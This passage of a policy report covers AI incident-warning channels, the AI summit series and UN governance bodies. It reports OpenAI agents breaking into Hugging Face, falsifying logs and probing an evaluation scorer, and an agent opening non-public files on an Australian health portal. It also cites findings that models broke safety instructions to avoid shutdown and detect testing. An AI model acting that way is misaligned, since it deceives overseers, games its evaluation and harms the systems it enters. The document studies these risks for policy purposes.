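The hardest part of the design is the threshold, which determines the events the other government hears about. Experts have suggested at least three kinds of threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that officials would escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require states to report any case of smallpox.

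The first test is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during a safety exercise at OpenAI. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI held the records that could settle the question, and found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

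Hugging Face is an American company, so the case did not test relations with China. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have faced a large, coordinated intrusion by American software with no explanation. An American official who denied on 14 July that the United States was involved would have been sincere but wrong. Chinese investigators could not easily have guessed the motive either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

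A threshold based on harm would probably have missed this case. California's law SB 53 generally applies only once an incident has killed or badly hurt over 50 people or destroyed property worth over $1 billion, according to Gomez and colleagues, and the published accounts describe nothing on that scale. The falsified logs might have met another of the law's triggers, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm.

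The second case involved an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. The portal's operator could have known about the breach from its access records, and OpenAI could have known from the agent's records. VOA reports that Australia publicly attributed the breach to an OpenAI agent, but does not say when it was discovered. The case meets Triolo's threshold, but it counts as loss of control only if nobody had told the agent to open the files, which a portal's operator cannot see. A government that discovered the breach on its own could easily suspect spying, because an espionage service might take the same files.

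Australia would also have received no warning through the US-China channel, which links only those two countries. Elmgren and Koh accept this limit because a small group is easier to coordinate, though they would leave room for others to join later.

In the third, hypothetical case, an AI-driven attack shuts a hospital in the other country. Chan uses an accidental version as an example of what the channel should cover. Hospital staff would know within minutes that their systems had failed, and the national authorities would probably know within hours, but none of them would necessarily know that AI was involved. If the attacker's model ran on a developer's servers, the developer might find traces once told where to look. If the attacker had downloaded an open model and run it privately, no developer would have any records. Brown reports that Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that Chinese open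 models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and that anyone can import them without guardrails. Attribution may therefore be slowest in the case that does the most damage.

| Case | Unauthorised access | Loss of developer control | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Met | Met | Probably not met |
| Australian health portal, 2026 | Met | Depends on the agent's instructions | Probably not met |
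| Hospital shutdown (hypothetical) | Met | Met if accidental, not if deliberate | Met |

A rule based on unauthorised access would cover all three cases, but also a huge number of trivial ones, since automated programs probe government websites all day. A better rule would require a warning when an agent acts outside its instructions and enters a foreign government's network or a critical service. Serious harm should be a separate trigger, whatever the cause. Gomez and colleagues similarly divide events into those that officials should escalate, those that deserve only an alert, and those they can discard. When they tested their criteria on ten cases, they classed an exposed database on a platform for AI agents as an alert because the actual harm was low but the potential harm was severe.

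The hospital case also shows that warnings need to travel in both directions. The government whose company built the system may not know about the incident, so the victim's government needs a way to ask whether an American or Chinese system is involved without making an accusation. Elmgren and Koh want to keep attribution, and attacks clearly carried out by a state, out of the channel. This is sensible for the later stages of an incident, but in the first hours nobody may know whether it is a state attack, and officials would have to be free to ask before they have decided.

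### Why governments used some earlier lines and ignored others

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in Geneva in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The line was a teleprinter link, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked.

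An early use of the Washington-Moscow hotline resembled an incident warning. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, because the Soviets could see them moving but not why. An AI developer's government would be in a similar position if it told another government that a swarm of AI agents had escaped from a test.

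The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more frequent trouble. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range, and the two navies agreed on rules, signals and a yearly meeting to review complaints. Naval officers ran it with little publicity. They kept using it because both navies had crews at risk every week and an officer who raised a complaint one year would meet the same counterparts the next.

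In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. These centres mostly exchanged routine messages, such as notices of missile launches and data that arms-control treaties required. The State Department runs the American centre, with a military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh treat it as a possible model for AI, in which the deputy would come from CAISI.

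Phone lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would make it useless in a fast-moving cyber incident. It went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

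The Soviet lines that worked carried regular traffic between people whose job was to answer, while the US-China lines were mostly kept for emergencies, when answering was a political decision. That only partly explains the difference. Moscow and Washington both feared accidental nuclear war, but Chinese officials have often suspected that American safety proposals were meant to constrain them. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". According to the same article, the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Bessent now believes that China has recognised how powerful its own open models are. If he is right, the two governments have more of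 a shared problem than they did in Geneva.

Godek and Elmgren find a more hopeful precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. However, China cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022 to protest against Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

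### Objections to the channel

Officials may refuse to send a warning because it reveals a weakness. A rival that reads a report of an escaped agent learns which safeguards failed, and perhaps how to defeat them. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to factual, technical information and keep participation voluntary. Chan proposes "selective sharing", according to China Daily, in which the two governments start with limited information, some of it already public, and expand from there. This would get them used to sharing at little risk, but it would help less with an incident that only one government knows about, when a warning is most valuable and the sender has the most to hide.

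False alarms are another worry. An early report may blame AI for an ordinary fault, and a receiver who takes it seriously may shut down networks or put forces on alert. Too many minor warnings would teach officials to ignore them. Separate levels for alerts and emergencies would help, as would requiring senders to say in their first message what they do not yet know. Gomez and colleagues warn that a continuous, widespread harm would always meet the conditions for escalation, making the trigger meaningless. Elmgren and Koh avoid this by excluding slow problems from the channel, which they would keep ready through regular non-emergency exchanges.

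The most serious objection is that nobody will answer in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian offices because military ones are especially exposed to political quarrels, though they admit that no US-China channel is immune. The history they recount weakens the case for civilian control, since the line that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 belonged to the political leaders. They also recognise that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms, but argue that it will have less reason to do so if both sides feel equally at risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the United States tried to limit such bargaining by keeping chip export controls out of its September proposal. But the dialogue is still part of the trade talks, so a dispute over chips could halt it.

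Unlike an unanswered telephone call, a written warning can be useful even when the other government refuses to talk, because officials there can read it and act on it without replying. Beijing could isolate a hospital network after an American warning even in a week when it refused to speak to Washington. The sender would not know whether the warning had helped, and could not ask for help in return. The channel would therefore still need an automatic receipt, so that no official has to decide whether relations are good enough to answer.

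## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits bring together dozens of governments and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The host government decides which states and companies to invite, picks the theme and leads the drafting of a declaration. The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. Hosts don't have to continue the previous host's work, and nobody is responsible for checking whether participants kept their promises.

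The series continues because governments volunteer to host. Britain confirmed the next hosts on the opening day at Bletchley Park, according to a UK government press release (2023). President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland offered Geneva during the New Delhi summit, and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Each host also names its summit. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", and no host since Britain has put "safety" in the title.

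### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives, and all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile as well as the United States and China. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

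The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is unusually direct about danger. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", because people misuse them or because developers fail to control them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that the models might amplify disinformation. They also admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

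The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration made only mild commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, write their own national policies in light of it, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration does not limit any model or require models to pass any test. It also covers innovation, public services and help for developing countries, which became themes of the later summits.

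In a smaller meeting on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed government testing of new models with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China is not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

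Bletchley also gave rise to a scientific review of AI risks, whose latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), lists ten countries and the EU, the same group behind the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders called for safety, innovation and inclusivity together, whereas most of the Bletchley text was about risk.

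Ministers from a larger group met the next day. Their statement has the support of 27 countries and the EU, but not China, according to the law firm Freshfields' analysis, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In substance, it is the most ambitious government text of the series. The ministers wanted to agree on thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk. Their examples were a model that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France.

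China's absence from both texts matters because a threshold is most useful if every country with frontier developers applies it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and signed the next summit's declaration in Paris. But the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the summit's most specific promises. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes the large American developers, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. More joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul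 Summit 2024* (2024) records the last addition on 7 February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. A safety framework is a written policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. The Seoul text describes how it should work:

- The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
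- It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close each model comes.
- It describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, including protection against theft of the model's weights.
- If no safeguard can do this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also promised to assign staff and money to this work, report publicly on how they do it, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

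These promises left the companies a lot of discretion and did not specify an inspector or penalties. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

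### How far the companies kept their promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by May 2025, three months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight still had not done so in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Companies that signed shortly before the deadline had some excuse for missing it in February but little excuse nine months later, and Zhipu had signed in May 2024, well before the deadline.

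The deadline does seem to have influenced some of the companies that met it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the leaders met in Paris. They might have published eventually anyway, but three competitors are unlikely to have picked the same ten days by chance. This is fairly good evidence that a summit changed companies' conduct, at least in when they published.

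Most of the frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve on 65 criteria, and the median score was about 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice of all its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. The review attributes part of the problem to vague wording, which makes it difficult to predict what a company would do or to judge later whether it met its commitments. SaferAI's criteria are demanding and more lenient ones would have produced higher scores, but a framework so vague that a company cannot violate it would fail on any criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the review in its discussion of company frameworks.

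SaferAI graded only the companies' written frameworks. It is harder to find out whether companies follow them, because the relevant tests and decisions take place inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* finds that this "often remains unclear" and recommends that companies hire outside reviewers to check. At the time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to do so.

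One dispute over compliance became public in August 2025, when Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They made the accusation because Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The Seoul text requires transparency but sets no deadline for it, so it does not settle the dispute.

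Companies have also loosened frameworks after publishing them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

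A revision is not in itself a breach, since the Seoul text allows developers to update their policies as they learn more about the risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also notes that developers may do this. OpenAI's change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments than Anthropic's. The promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for what competitors do, and a company is most likely to want such an exception when keeping the promise starts to hurt its business.

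As a group, the Seoul commitments remain at step 3 on the outcome scale. Eight companies have published no framework, and the existing frameworks are mainly more detailed promises, not reports on whether the companies kept their original ones. Some signatories come closer to step 5, voluntary commitments with reporting, by publishing test results for individual models. The frameworks may still matter more than the step 3 rating suggests, because legislators have begun to build on them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

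### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France wanted to widen the discussion beyond safety to jobs, culture, public-interest uses and investment. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Their priorities were to narrow the digital divide, keep markets open to competition, protect workers and limit AI's energy use. They treated safe and trustworthy AI as one goal among many.

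The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. In a speech at the summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. He also cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, which made it harder for Washington to accept a text that China had signed. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

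Vance thought governments were worrying too much about the dangers of AI, while Britain thought the statement did too little about some of them. Changing the statement to satisfy either the United States or Britain would probably have made it less acceptable to the other.

Companies were supposed to present their frameworks at this summit, but speakers paid more attention to the benefits of AI than to its risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concluded that this cast doubt on the future of the Seoul commitments.

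### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It lasted five days, and about 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). India organised the programme around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science.

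Reports disagree about how many countries endorsed the declaration because the number kept rising. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

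The list includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. They did not necessarily refuse, as they may never have taken part.

Governments with so little in common could all accept the text because it requires almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers "take note of" most of the initiatives it mentions, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without supporting it. These initiatives include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for others to copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

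The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley declaration used "risk" or "risks" more than fifteen times. The closest the New Delhi text comes to the subject is a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which the endorsers agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and support voluntary measures led by industry. They do not mention biological weapons, loss of control or frontier models.

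Officials settled this approach before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft sent to national delegations nine days before the leaders' meeting. It opens with nearly the same preamble as the final text and leaves the number of countries blank.

The United States could sign the New Delhi declaration because it contains nothing resembling regulation. Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had rejected the Paris statement partly for neglecting national security, which the New Delhi text covers even less. Britain may have decided that staying outside a declaration with such wide support would achieve nothing, or it may not have wanted to differ from the United States.

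Companies also made new promises. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one by participating companies to produce evidence on how people use AI and how this affects jobs, skills and productivity. Another concerns testing models in more languages and local settings. These promises don't replace the Seoul commitments, but they also don't ask companies to hold back a dangerous model.

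| Text | Supporters | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Severe risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Shared thresholds for severe risk |
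| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies | No | Yes | Inclusion, sustainability, public interest |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Access, growth and development |

### Whether wider membership was worth the change

Critics believe the summits have abandoned the job Britain created them to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the 2025 Paris summit a missed opportunity because governments had not kept pace with the technology. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, makes a similar case in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* ("The Geneva AI summit must bring results"). He argues that AI systems now become more powerful within weeks or months, while developers still do most of the testing of their own models. He says the world needs an international basis for handling extreme risks,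 as it already has for nuclear energy and large banks, and that this cannot wait for a later summit.

Defenders of the change reply that Bletchley reflected the concerns of a few rich countries. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise. They are more immediately concerned with whether they can afford computing power, whether models work in their languages and what will happen to jobs. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* treats the change in themes since Bletchley as a reflection of each host's character rather than a failure. A related essay at eTrade for all objects to the choice between "doomers", who see AI as a threat to human existence, and "accelerationists", who want unlimited growth. It recommends a more practical discussion of what AI does for citizens and their communities.

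The wider membership helps with questions of access, where a rule made without poorer countries would have little legitimacy. It helps less with controlling frontier models. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, were both at Bletchley, so the newcomers are mostly countries that use or import AI. They still matter to safety, because anyone can run an open model in any country and a criminal may choose a country with weak enforcement, but the New Delhi endorsers did not promise to address this.

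The series also probably did not have to give up its language on risk to gain members. The 26 countries that supported both declarations, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda, had all endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023. Since then the hosts have chosen other themes, and the American government has changed. A future host could therefore bring the subject back without necessarily losing the Global South. Washington's agreement may be harder to get, although Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen summit suggests that the American position has moved since Vance's speech.

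Supporters of the wider series can also point out that the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments still stand. But the series has no secretariat, so an earlier commitment stays on the agenda only if the next host puts it there, and India did not ask the eight companies for their missing frameworks.

### The plan for Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). NDTV (2026) reports that the UN's telecommunications agency will hold AI for Good, its annual AI conference, directly before or after the summit. Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

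In August 2026, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, set two priorities for the 2027 Geneva AI summit: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN particle laboratory from 2016 to 2025, to carry out the plan. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

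That is a small budget for such a summit. The government dropped the idea of a leaders' meeting to save money and wants companies to pay part of the bill, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* ("Giant summit in Geneva"). Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI, who may know the subject better than their presidents but will have less power to make concessions on the spot. The Federal Council has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

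Swiss officials also want the summit to establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance, as Rediff reports. This addresses the main weakness of the series, but the officials have not said what the processes would be. The most concrete idea comes from Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, who wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would then develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) ("Albert Rösti continues to insist on minimal AI regulation"). Two hosts working on one text would be new for the series. To reach step 4, they would also need a body or named officials responsible for continuing the work between summits.

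Rösti, who is not aiming for strict rules, told a technology conference in September 2026 that companies should largely set their own standards for trustworthy AI, because he did not want to stifle innovation. He considered it a good sign that large American AI companies had voluntarily decided to slow down.

In October, members of all the party groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, called on the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* ("Switzerland must put risks at the heart of the AI summit"). They want it to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the most powerful models. They also ask it to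 support an international network for independent evaluation and verification.

In November the government opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the motion's concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) ("Federal Council rejects first motion on the AI summit"). The same month it agreed to accept the cross-party motions without giving a reason, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* ("Federal Council accepts call for leadership on AI safety"). The National Council still had to vote on them. Even if they pass, they can only oblige Switzerland to ask for minimum standards, which the United States and China would have to agree to. In New Delhi, both countries endorsed a text that does not mention risk.

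## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

All 193 member states may attend the United Nations by right, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses the guests. Two UN bodies have worked on AI on that basis since 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review the research and report to that meeting.

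### What an open forum gains and gives up

A forum open to every state includes governments that a selected group has little reason to invite. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, a minister spoke for the Maldives, where about half a million people live across a thousand islands. He was less concerned with the most advanced models than with whether people far from the capital would get the same public services as those in it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Many small and poor countries face the same problem, but the G7 would be unlikely to put it on its agenda.

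Open membership also means that a government can't dismiss a UN text as the work of a club that excluded it, as it could with a G7 code.

The UN process has been slow compared with the development of AI. UN members decided to create the Dialogue and the scientific panel on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They took eleven months to settle the terms, and the first full session of the Dialogue opened more than 21 months after the original decision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled three to five times between the decision and the first session. The Dialogue also meets only once a year. It closed on 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's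 agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and delegates will not meet again until May 2027.

Large forums are also less precise. The smaller group of ministers in Seoul could at least discuss thresholds for severe risk, but the UN resolution that created the Dialogue lists seven broad subjects, from safe AI to open-source software, and sets no threshold for any of them.

### The resolution of August 2025

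Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the Dialogue and the scientific panel, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) makes the Dialogue a place to discuss cooperation and share experience, with no power to make rules. Governments meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. Each session has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, which other governments do not have to approve.

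The panel must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe what policy should be. It reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect a company's models or demand data. Its knowledge of frontier AI therefore depends largely on what developers, government institutes and academics choose to publish.

The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgment. UN staff cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Under this rule the United States and China have two members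 each, although most of the world's frontier developers are based in those two countries.

The panel and the Dialogue must not address military uses of AI. This restriction broadened during the negotiations. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. By 17 July 2025, the draft applied it to the resolution, the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

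The boundary between civilian and military uses is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because the same system can help a hospital, a criminal or an army. The panel may assess whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but it has no mandate to examine how armed forces would use one. The understandings that American and Chinese leaders reached in Lima and Shenzhen are also outside its mandate. At the opening of the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called again for controls on autonomous weapons, which governments discuss in a separate forum.

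### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly approved Guterres's list of 40 names by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in opposing the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

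The vote was lopsided, but support for the panel was not universal. The 117 states in favour make up about 61 per cent of the UN's membership, and 72 member states did not vote. Delegations miss UN votes for many reasons, so these absences are not evidence of opposition.

The American delegate called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

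The United States could have demanded a vote when the Assembly created the panel in August 2025, but did not. It made its opposition clear on 24 September at the UN Security Council's open debate on AI, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no other country pushed back.

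### The panel's first report

The panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first report, which Guterres launched in New York on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members call the report preliminary and claim only "broad consensus" on it, so no individual member has to endorse every point.

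Much of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is about the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess advanced AI models and depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

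The panel also finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and points to growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

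These findings overlap with those of the International AI Safety Report, the review that began at Bletchley. But the Assembly commissioned the UN report, so delegates from countries with no AI laboratory can cite it as their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's work. That decision protects the panel from the American charge that it wants to regulate, but it leaves even a minister who accepts every finding without guidance on what to do next.

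### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at Palexpo, the venue for the 2027 summit. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 member states sent no delegation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. The figure of 4,200 in a co-chair's closing speech refers to registrations.

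The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The agenda covered both, with sessions on the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight.

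Speakers proposed many practical schemes, but none became a joint decision. Chile wanted a network of countries where developers could test AI under common rules, and Thailand offered itself as a testing ground. Germany announced a national AI safety and security institute.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later described: AI promises benefits if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Almost any delegation could accept these points because they leave open who should pay, which safeguards a model needs and what happens to a company that ignores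 them.

| Matter | Status |
|---|---|
| Dialogue sessions in 2026 and 2027 | Agreed without a vote in 2025 |
| Forty panel members until February 2029 | Approved by majority vote |
| Four areas of "emerging convergence" | Judgment of the two co-chairs |
| Testing networks, new funding, a shared safety baseline | Discussed only |
| "Common understandings" on priorities | Due for negotiation around the 2027 session |

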